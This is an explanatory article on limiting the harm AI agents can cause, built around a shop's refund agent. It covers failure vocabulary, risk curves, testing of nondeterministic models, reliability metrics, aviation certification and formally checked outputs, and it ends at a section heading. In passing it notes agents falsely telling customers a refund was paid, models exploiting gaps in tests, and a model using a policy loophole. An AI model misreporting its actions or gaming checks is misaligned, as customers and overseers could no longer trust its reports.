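# Risk bounding for probabilistic AI systems: why correctness guarantees designed for deterministic software do not carry over

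## Failure, risk and the two kinds of bound

Risk bounding means limiting how much harm a machine learning system can cause when it fails. Correctness bounding limits, or claims to limit, how often the system fails, usually on the evidence of tests it passed before deployment. Developers of ordinary software have relied on correctness bounding for decades. They specify what a program must do, run it on a sample of cases, and take a clean result as evidence about the cases they didn't run. That inference is much weaker for learned models, such as the large language models behind AI agents (programs that take actions, such as sending messages or moving money, as well as producing text). Developers of these systems therefore have to rely more on limiting the harm a failure can cause.

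Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle about 1,000 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy, and either pays or declines. Legitimate refunds average $40. The account the agent pays from allows payments of up to $100,000 each, 2,500 times the average refund, and at first no other limit applies to the agent's payments. This example will help explain most of the terms below.

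### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary engineers use to describe how computer systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. In the shop, a clerk might type a return window of 300 days into the policy file instead of 30. That is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. Then a customer asks about a coat bought last spring and the agent marks the order as eligible, which is an error. The failure occurs when the shop pays the refund. If the customer gives up before then, the error never leads to a failure and probably nobody notices it.

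Written specifications can contain mistakes, so a system can match its specification and still not deliver correct service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore count departures from what people implicitly expect of a system as failures, along with departures from what they wrote down. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund any item that a customer reports as damaged, and a customer reports the same lamp twice. Two refunds would comply with the policy, but the owner would still call the second one a failure. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures can be subjective and disputed, and that people sometimes recognise one only from its consequences.

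AI agents make disputes over what counts as a failure common. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, so the test marked it as failed. Anthropic sides with the model, but an airline might consider the result a failure.

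Failures also differ in severity, which is the size of the loss they cause. Avižienis and colleagues grade severity against the benefit of correct service. A minor failure causes a loss about as large as that benefit, and a catastrophic one causes a loss orders of magnitude larger. By that measure, a wrongful $40 refund is minor and a wrongful payment of $100,000 is catastrophic. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, even if they are frequent.

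### Risk

The most widely used definition of risk includes both frequency and severity. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? They define risk as the full set of answers, each a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x it does.

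From the set one can compute a single number, the expected loss, by multiplying each probability by its severity and adding up:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Kaplan and Garrick think it is misleading to treat this sum as the risk itself, as people often do, and the refund agent shows why. Suppose one shop's agent wrongly pays $40 on one request in 100. Another shop's agent never makes that mistake, but it wrongly pays $100,000 on one request in 250,000. The expected loss is 40 cents per request in both shops. Yet the first shop loses about $400 every day and can budget for it, while the second loses nothing for months and then, about once in 250 days, loses $100,000 at once, which a small firm might not survive.

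Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve to the sum. For any amount of damage, the curve gives the probability of suffering at least that much. Plotted on logarithmic scales, it flattens out on the left at the probability of any damage at all and drops away on the right at the maximum possible damage. These two limits illustrate the two kinds of bound. Correctness bounding lowers the flat part on the left, and risk bounding moves the drop on the right toward smaller damage.

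### The two bounds

A correctness bound is an upper limit on the probability that any failure happens at all. That probability is the sum of the p's if the scenarios do not overlap. A risk bound is an upper limit on every x, regardless of the p's. For the shop, a correctness bound might be that the agent mishandles at most one request in a thousand, and a risk bound might be that no refund can exceed a fixed amount. The agent could meet the first bound and still issue a refund of any size on a request it mishandles, or meet the second and still mishandle any number of requests.

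The evidence for a correctness bound comes from tests, which for a learned model can support at best a statistical claim about the tested conditions. A risk bound relies instead on a loss cap, an upper limit on losses that something other than the AI system enforces.

Safety engineering has mostly tried to limit how often failures occur. Bloomfield and Rushby summarize the usual reasoning: risk is severity times frequency, so if severity is fixed, one limits risk by limiting frequency. Risk bounding treats frequency as unknown, or as known only under conditions that may change, and limits severity instead.

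Critics of risk analysis complain that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a last category for everything nobody thought of, but analysts then have to estimate its probability from judgement and whatever evidence is available. One advantage of a ceiling on payments is that it applies to unforeseen failures as well as familiar ones, provided the harm takes the form of a payment.

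Both labels are descriptive rather than established terms. In general usage, lowering either factor "bounds risk". *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that the word can also mean the probability that a system fails within a given time, in which case only a correctness bound would be a risk bound. Avižienis and colleagues include both factors when they define a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". So someone who reads elsewhere that a company has bounded the risk of its AI system should ask which factor the company limited.

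Some recent work on AI agents does measure the factors separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of which simulates customer service and includes issuing refunds. They scored how often an agent broke a rule separately from how severe the violations were, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for every model. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

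Rabanser and colleagues describe the severity side of this as "bounded" harm, but their score is the average severity of the violations found in testing, which doesn't limit how severe a later violation can be. An agent whose wrongful refunds in testing were all under $50 would score well, but could still pay out $100,000 the following week if the account allowed it. Severity measured in tests is therefore the same kind of statistical evidence as a measured failure rate, and it becomes a risk bound only when something enforces it as a limit.

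### Trustworthiness and dependability

Bloomfield and Rushby draw the nearest established contrast, between two perspectives on assurance, the justification of confidence in a system. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance in the AI component itself. They train it carefully, fine-tune it, give it internal guardrails and examine its behaviour, and then claim on that evidence that it will behave acceptably. Under the dependability perspective, they place as little trust in the AI component as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered, that check its behaviour as it runs. Designs fall on a spectrum according to how much their safety argument relies on the AI component, from entirely at the trustworthiness end to not at all at the dependability end. Bloomfield and Rushby work towards the dependability end because they consider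 it infeasible at present to understand a learned model well enough to show that it is free of faults. They grant that pure cases are rare. The system that checks a self-driving car, for example, has to perceive other vehicles and may need machine learning to do it.

This contrast does not match the two bounds exactly, because it concerns where trust is placed, whereas the bounds differ in which factor of risk they limit. If the shop adds a checking program that catches 99 of every 100 bad refunds, it moves towards dependability by reducing how often the whole system fails. A program that blocks every refund above a set amount also belongs to the dependability perspective, but it limits severity. Bloomfield and Rushby cover limits on severity under failure management, where they describe designs that steer a failing system into a safe kind of failure, such as a faulty train that comes to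 a halt. The train is still out of service, at a cost to somebody, but it has not hit anything.

### The vocabulary of acceptance testing

An acceptance test is used to decide whether a system is good enough to put into use. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use, with use beginning once the system has passed all its acceptance tests. Running an acceptance test requires a specification, a supply of demands, and a grader.

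The specification states what the system must do, precisely enough to judge any output. Writing one is tedious but possible for a payroll program, and harder for the refund agent. "Refund customers who have a fair claim" describes the job well enough for a human clerk, but two people could apply it to the same request and disagree. Anthropic proposes that a test case is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it.

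A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as a refund request. The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from a stated set of conditions. These terms come from protection systems, which act only when needed. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of the software-based reactor protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had a required failure probability of one in a thousand demands. Systems that run continuously, such as aircraft flight controls, have hourly requirements instead, for example one failure in a billion flight hours. The per-demand measure suits the refund agent because it handles separate requests.

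A system has a failure probability only under a stated set of conditions. Littlewood points out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The relevant conditions are called the operational profile, which is the mix of demands that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. The shop's profile might consist mostly of clothes that did not fit, with some damaged parcels, a rush after Christmas and a small amount of fraud. In Musa and Ackerman's *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989), the supplier and the customer first agree on the profile, and the acceptance test then consists of runs drawn from it at random.

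Test results are evidence about a failure probability only if the test cases are drawn at random. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, reserve the term "statistical testing" for tests in which each case is as likely to appear as it is in actual use, and they regard direct estimates of reliability as an advantage unique to this kind of testing. Much testing of AI agents does not meet this condition. For example, Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. This is sensible advice for improving an agent, but a pass rate on past failures does not estimate how often the agent will fail on future requests.

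The last element is the grader, the person, program or model that decides whether a tested output was a failure. Software engineers call it a test oracle. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Ordinary code is fast and reproducible but rejects valid answers that its programmers did not foresee. AI models can handle open-ended answers but can give different verdicts on the same one. Human experts are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. Graders also make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service test because other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

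A grader also has to check the record in the shop's database, because an agent may tell a customer that the refund is on its way when no payment exists. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that includes this kind of check. The test requires that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through, and that the amount was at most $100. The $100 limit marks the agent down for paying too much in the test, but it is not a loss cap, because it does not stop a larger payment once the agent is at work.

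## What it means for an AI system to fail at random

A failure probability treats each failure as a chance event. For an AI agent, the chance can come from how a language model picks its words, rounding in the hardware, the mix of requests that arrive, or the tester's ignorance of how often the system fails. Deterministic programs also fail unpredictably, and some programs that draw random numbers come with mathematical guarantees, so the random choice of words does not by itself explain the weakness of AI testing.

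### Sampling and rounding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use random draws on purpose, because variety makes text more fluent and lets a system try several lines of reasoning and take a vote among the answers. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

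In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. A model's probabilities come from very long sums. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up those sums. When traffic changes, the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, and the probabilities shift slightly.

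The most probable token usually stays the same, but it can change when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and something else, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny shift makes "butter" more probable, and the rest of the text may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes the same effect in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the answer.

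Thinking Machines shows that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gives results identical to the last bit. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given for varying outputs, that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. The server is deterministic if every user's request counts as part of its input, but each user knows only their own prompt, so the result looks random to them. Engineers can remove this variation by making the hardware add in the same order however many requests it processes together, though this slows it down.

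### Random requests and uncertain testers

Ordinary software can also fail at irregular intervals. Suppose the online shop replaces its refund agent with a conventional program that follows the policy file exactly, including the clerk's return window of 300 days instead of 30. The program wrongly refunds every item returned between 31 and 300 days after purchase and gets everything else right. Running it again on the same request produces the same result.

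Now suppose that one request in 500 concerns such an item and that customers write in independently. With 1,000 requests a day, the shop will average two failures a day. Solely because of variation in what customers ask about, it will see none on about one day in seven and five or more on about one day in 19.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes software failure as random. A program starts with a finite number of faults, and its inputs trigger them unpredictably, some much more often than others. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

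They model failures as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate, written λ. The chance of getting through a time t without a failure is then

P(no failure in time t) = e^(−λt)

and the average wait for the next failure is 1/λ. The program needs no internal randomness for this formula to hold. The mix of inputs does have to stay the same, because λ describes the program and its operational profile together.

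Nobody knows λ in advance, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini represent an observer's beliefs about λ with a separate probability distribution, which the observer updates as test results come in. Suppose the shop's owner starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent mishandles one request in 100 and one in 1,000. After 300 randomly drawn requests without a failure, the owner should put the chance of the worse rate at about 6%. The tests change the owner's belief but not the agent's failure rate. More testing can nearly eliminate this kind of uncertainty, but it can't make the next randomly drawn token predictable.

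### A frozen agent and a random primality test

Safety engineers have long valued software that behaves repeatably, and Rabanser and colleagues cite standards in aviation, rail signalling and nuclear power that call for it. But making language models repeatable may not be enough to earn them the same guarantees.

Suppose engineers make the refund agent deterministic. They fix the seed, which is the number from which the software generates all its random draws, and the order in which it adds the numbers in every sum. The agent's reply now depends only on its input, which is the customer's message and the accompanying records. If the agent handled an input correctly in testing, it will handle that same input correctly every time.

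Freezing the agent's random seed does not change the chance of failure on an untested request. Suppose that before freezing, the agent mishandled any given request with probability 2%, depending on its random draws. Freezing it with a randomly chosen seed makes each request either always fail or never fail. About 2% of requests will always fail, and the uncertainty now comes from the owner not knowing which ones, rather than from the agent's draws. The chance that the next new request fails is therefore still 2%. More generally, if p(x) is the original agent's failure probability on request x, the chance of failure on a new request is the average of p(x) over the operational profile, both before and after freezing.

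Even a reworded prompt is a new request. Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked perfectly reliable on a prompt's standard wording failed at substantial rates when they paraphrased or reordered it. They conclude that testers should measure a model's variation rather than try to eliminate it, and that a single deterministic run hides rare, dangerous outputs. They also make a stronger claim, that determinism harms the models themselves, which a software team doesn't need to settle. Repeatable output does help engineers reproduce a failure and check that they have fixed it.

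Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested something close to the frozen agent. They gave agents tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer, first with ordinary sampling and then at temperature zero with arithmetic that did not depend on batch size. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for an agent built on the model Qwen. None of the three became fully repeatable, since small changes in the computer's state can still change what an agent does. The mixed results are not surprising, because always taking the most probable token differs from sampling with a fixed seed and can raise or lower the average success rate.

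The Miller–Rabin primality test, by contrast, draws random numbers and has a proved limit on its error. To test an odd number n, the program first writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, with d odd. It picks a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1, raises a to the powers d, 2d, 4d and so on up to 2ˢ⁻¹d, and divides each result by n, keeping the remainder. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If the program finds neither, n is certainly composite (not prime). Otherwise n passes this round.

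A composite number can pass the test by luck. Take n = 9, so that n − 1 = 2³ × 1. If the program draws a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4 and 7, which show that 9 is composite. Of the eight values it could draw, only 1 and 8 let 9 pass. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that at most a quarter of the possible values let any given odd composite number pass. Each round uses a fresh draw, so a composite number passes k rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for ten rounds.

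This bound covers every odd composite number, including untested ones and ones an adversary picks. Its only probabilities come from the program's own random draws, which the programmer controls. Removing the randomness would weaken the test. A deterministic version that always used a = 2 would pass 2,047 (23 × 89) as prime every time.

Determinism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a guarantee. Miller–Rabin is randomized, but it has a guarantee because a proof bounds its error probability for every input. The frozen agent has no such proof, even though it is deterministic.

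### Why run-to-run variation still matters

A shop still has reason to care whether its agent repeats itself. What has to repeat is the decision, since two differently worded emails can approve the same refund. Consider two agents that each succeed on 90% of tasks. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. Agent B fails on any task one time in ten. A test that runs each task once can't tell them apart. The difference appears when an agent repeats a randomly chosen task:

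| Runs of the task | Chance that A succeeds every time | Chance that B succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% |

Agent A's chance stays at 90% because only the choice of task is random. Agent B needs eight independent successes, so its chance is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Agent A will always succeed at a task it has passed once, and the shop can look for the kinds of request that fail and send them to a human. Agent B still has a 10% chance of failing a task it has passed before. If it wrongly approves a bad claim one time in ten, a dishonest customer who submits the claim eight times has a 57% chance of getting paid at least once. However, if the shop can spot a failure before it takes effect, agent B will probably succeed on a second attempt, whereas agent A would repeat the mistake.

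Researchers measure repeated success with pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it for one task, they run the task n times, count the successes c, and compute

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 80%. A more forgiving and widely used measure, pass@k, asks only for at least one success in k attempts.

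The two measures can differ widely. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Real agents fall between agents A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of single runs and solved 61% of tasks in all three of three runs. If its failures had been spread evenly and independently like agent B's, it would have solved only about 35% of tasks all three times, so most of its failures recurred on the same tasks.

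Unclear instructions account for some of the variation. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grader would accept, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. The original wording of some tasks allowed several reasonable readings, and the agent could follow different ones in different runs.

### How consistent agents have become

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability as well as severity. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service simulation. The second was GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They planned five runs of each task at temperature zero, but ran reasoning models on their default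 settings because those models do not let users set the temperature.

For each task, the researchers take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and compute

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

They then average the result over all tasks. The formula is 1 − p(1 − p)/¼, where p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcomes and ¼ is its largest possible value. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Agent A would score 1, and agent B would approach 0.64 over many runs. The measure tends to overstate consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs.

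The team's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 for agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%. These scores use a corrected formula, because the preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results and so made consistency look too low. A high score does not imply competence. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% for that 2024 model but a consistency of 0.761, which is high because the model failed so regularly.

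Outcome consistency feeds into an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency also covers whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under technical faults and reworded instructions, and predictability is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

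Most agents coped well when the researchers made tool calls fail at random, but some did worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rates. On τ-bench, though, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, so a shop could not use it to decide which requests to send to a human.

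The Princeton team reports the same pattern in the most recent models it studied. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the results do not cover anything released after May 2026.

How far reliability lags depends partly on how it is measured. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. For the later model, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829. Accuracy rose by 19 points, while consistency barely changed. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five. If that is right, GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, but the number of tasks solved in every run rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. That is a large improvement for a business that wants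 requests handled correctly every time. The consistency score barely reflects it because a task that always fails counts the same as one that always succeeds.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Other scaffolds could give different results. They also describe their choice of measures as partly subjective. Running models at temperature zero may overstate an agent's consistency in practice if it needs a higher temperature to do its best work.

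In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether accuracy might rise so far that unpredictable failures stop mattering. They think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They grant that reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. At 1,000 requests a day, the refund agent would mishandle one request a day at 99.9% accuracy and one every 100 days at 99.999%. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on how much a mistake costs the shop, which could be $40 or $100,000.

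## Why guarantees for deterministic software do not carry over

Engineers often trust a conventional program on inputs they never tested, and they are often right to. Determinism can't be the whole reason, because the frozen refund agent is deterministic too and still fails on new requests. The argument that this trust does not extend to learned models has three premises:

1. Passing tests supports a claim about untested cases only if engineers also have a specification and understand how the system works inside.
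2. Many of the tasks people give to AI systems have no complete specification.
3. Nobody yet understands the inside of a large learned model well enough to argue from the tested cases to the rest.

The inference fails if either a specification or an understanding of the design is missing. All three premises are open to objections, and one objection leads to an exception for outputs that a computer can check one at a time.

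### From tested cases to untested ones

Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, asks how anyone could know that a multiplier in his university's computer was correct. The circuit multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers, so it had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 quadrillion. At tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would receive only a tiny fraction of those inputs in its working life, but nobody knew which ones, so it had to be right on all of them. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can only test a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concludes that engineers have to take the circuit's internal structure into account, and adds as a corollary that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence".

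Taken literally, the remark is false. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing every one of them proves it correct. For example, a function that takes the age of an order in days, from 0 to 365, needs 366 tests. This objection does not affect the first premise, which concerns systems that engineers can't test exhaustively, including anything that reads customers' messages.

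Testing those systems relies on knowledge of their structure. Suppose the shop's conventional refund program has a line that approves a return if the order is at most 30 days old. A reviewer can see from the code that the order's age matters only in this comparison, so all ages up to 30 days follow one path through the program and all greater ages follow the other. Testers can therefore divide the inputs into classes that the program treats alike, a method called equivalence partitioning. They try one age from each class plus the boundary values of 30 and 31, where programmers most often make mistakes. These four tests cover every possible age. A correct result at 12 days is evidence about 17 days only because the reviewer knows that the code treats them the same way. If a programmer had added a special rule for day 17, the four tests would miss it, but a careful reviewer would see it in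 the code. Testers need the specification just as much, to know which answer is right for each class.

A proof extends this reasoning to all inputs at once. One of Dijkstra's small examples uses two numbers, r and d, where r is at least 0 and less than d. The program halves d. Then, if the new d is no greater than r, it subtracts d from r. Dijkstra wants to show that r is still at least 0 and less than d afterwards. Halving d leaves r less than twice the new d. There are now two possibilities:

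- If d ≤ r, the program subtracts d, which leaves r at least 0 and less than d.
- If d > r, the program does nothing more, and r is already less than d.

These two cases cover infinitely many pairs of numbers, and nobody has to run the program.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that halving is exact. Many programming languages round whole-number division down, so half of 7 is 3. Starting from d = 7 and r = 6, the program would then set both d and r to 3, and r would no longer be less than d. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, make the general point that a proof concerns abstract objects, such as a program's text and a formal statement of its requirements. It can't establish that a physical computer running the program will do what its users need. It also doesn't help if the requirements are wrong, as with the clerk's 300-day return window.

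### How aviation argues from design

Aviation shows how much engineers can rely on design. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this requires a rate of about one failure in a billion hours, because a modern type may make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. If they know nothing else about a system, n hours without failure give it only about an even chance of running another n hours without failure.

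Approval of aircraft software therefore depends mainly on evidence about how developers built it. DO-178C, the standard behind most approvals of airborne software, requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in every decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. If some code never runs during these tests, the developers have to explain why it is there. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, this kind of approval rests on showing that the specification captures what safety requires, that the code matches the specification, and that any code no requirement calls for, such as the unused parts of a software library, is harmless. Bertolino and Strigini point out that the aviation standard of their time did not ask for statistical evidence of reliability.

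Bertolino and Strigini also explain mathematically why evidence about design can support claims that test results can't. Let P_perf be the probability that a program has no relevant faults, and let θ be the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have faults. If demands are independent, the chance of getting through T of them without a failure is

P(no failure in T demands) = P_perf + (1 − P_perf) × (1 − θ)ᵀ

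As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. Bertolino and Strigini consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. Suppose engineers could show by testing that a critical system fails on only one flight in ten million. The chance of at least one failure in the fleet's lifetime would still be about 30%. If instead they are 90% sure that the system has no dangerous faults, the chance of a failure is at most 10%, however many flights the fleet makes.

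Confidence in the design also makes test results more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours of testing without failure suggest that it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing.

For the refund agent, P_perf is effectively zero, because nobody seriously claims that a language model handles every possible request correctly, so only the shrinking term is left. Even if the agent failed on one request in 100,000, it would have less than a 3% chance of handling a year of 365,000 requests without a failure.

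Aviation's record suggests that the method works. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial crash on record has been blamed on a failure of software certified under the DO-178 standards. That claim covers only failures of the software itself, however. Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes linked to MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, among system failures, which often occur even though each component meets its own requirements.

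### Tasks without a complete specification

The 30-day rule is easy to specify, but a rule for deciding which claims are fair is not. Developers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write down the rule they need. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo et al., 2026) notes that the correct output of an AI system is often undefined, uncertain or known only approximately.

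One of the two industrial systems in the study estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs. No formula gives the right answer, so an expert worked out an acceptable range for each test image by hand. The system's estimates had to fall within these ranges for at least 70% of the images. That requirement is exact, but it specifies a success rate, not the correct output for each photograph. An expert still has to examine each new photograph to tell whether the system's estimate is acceptable.

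Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI projects often have no explicit functional requirements, which leaves nothing to verify the system against. Many AI tasks do have exact specifications, however. A sorted list must be in order, a timetable must not double-book a room, and a mathematical proof must follow the rules of logic.

### When a computer can check each output

Suppose someone asks an unreliable model for two factors of 2,047, the number that fooled the deterministic primality test. The model first answers 31 × 66, then 23 × 89. Multiplying each pair shows that the first answer is wrong, since it gives 2,046, and that the second is right. This check is valid regardless of how the model arrived at 23 × 89 or how many wrong answers came before.

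More generally, let x be a task, y a proposed output and S(x, y) the statement that y meets the specification for x. Suppose a checking program has the property that, for every x and y,

if the checker accepts y for task x, then S(x, y) is true.

Every output the checker accepts is then correct, even if the model is usually wrong. The model's failure rate affects how long the system takes and how often it returns nothing. The checker examines every output, so the guarantee does not rely on inference from tested outputs to untested ones. It therefore still holds if the mix of tasks changes or an attacker chooses the tasks.

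Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) apply this idea to mathematics and software. In Rocq, a user states a theorem and enters commands that break it into simpler goals. When no goals remain, the formal proof is complete, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it against the rules of logic.

*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, an AI agent that writes such proofs. On one lemma (an intermediate statement in a longer proof) about a small test program, 48 of the agent's 59 attempted steps failed, but it finished a valid proof in under three minutes. Overall, it proved 30.9% of the lemmas taken from software and 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas. A refund agent that failed at more than two thirds of its tasks would be useless, but when AutoRocq fails, the lemma only remains unproved, and the user knows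 it.

The output can also be a program with a proof about how it behaves. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the computer scientist David Dalrymple contrasts code that passes tests with code that carries a proof verified by a trusted kernel. A model can learn to exploit gaps in a set of tests, but a proof has to hold for all cases. An AI could write the shop's 30-day rule as ordinary code, with a proof that the code never approves a return after 30 days. Once the kernel had accepted the proof, the shop could run the code without the model, and the guarantee would cover every order.

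That guarantee covers only what the theorem states. A program that declines every return would satisfy a theorem that no return is approved after 30 days, but honest customers couldn't return anything. The shop would also have to specify which returns the program must approve. The checker cannot verify that the theorem matches what the shop intended. The trusted base also includes the kernel, the hardware and whatever connects the checked output to the system's action.

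Automation makes it more important to state the right theorem. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for an ARIA research programme, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as machines take over the search for proofs. People will have to audit these carefully, and Ammann wants tools that help them by revealing hidden assumptions and borderline cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby would extend the method to plans, schedules and physical designs, which engineers can often check with analysis tools or simulators. They note that it might fail if an AI proposes a design too unusual for the checking tool to handle, such as an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ. It also does not work in areas such as strategies for real-world situations, where there is no reliable way to check a proposal before acting on it.

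Refunds fall partly inside the exception. An ordinary program can check that an order exists, that it is less than 31 days old and that nobody has already refunded it, but not whether a lamp was broken when it arrived. The shop can therefore guarantee that every payment meets those three conditions, but it still depends on the agent's judgement for the rest.

### Looking inside the network

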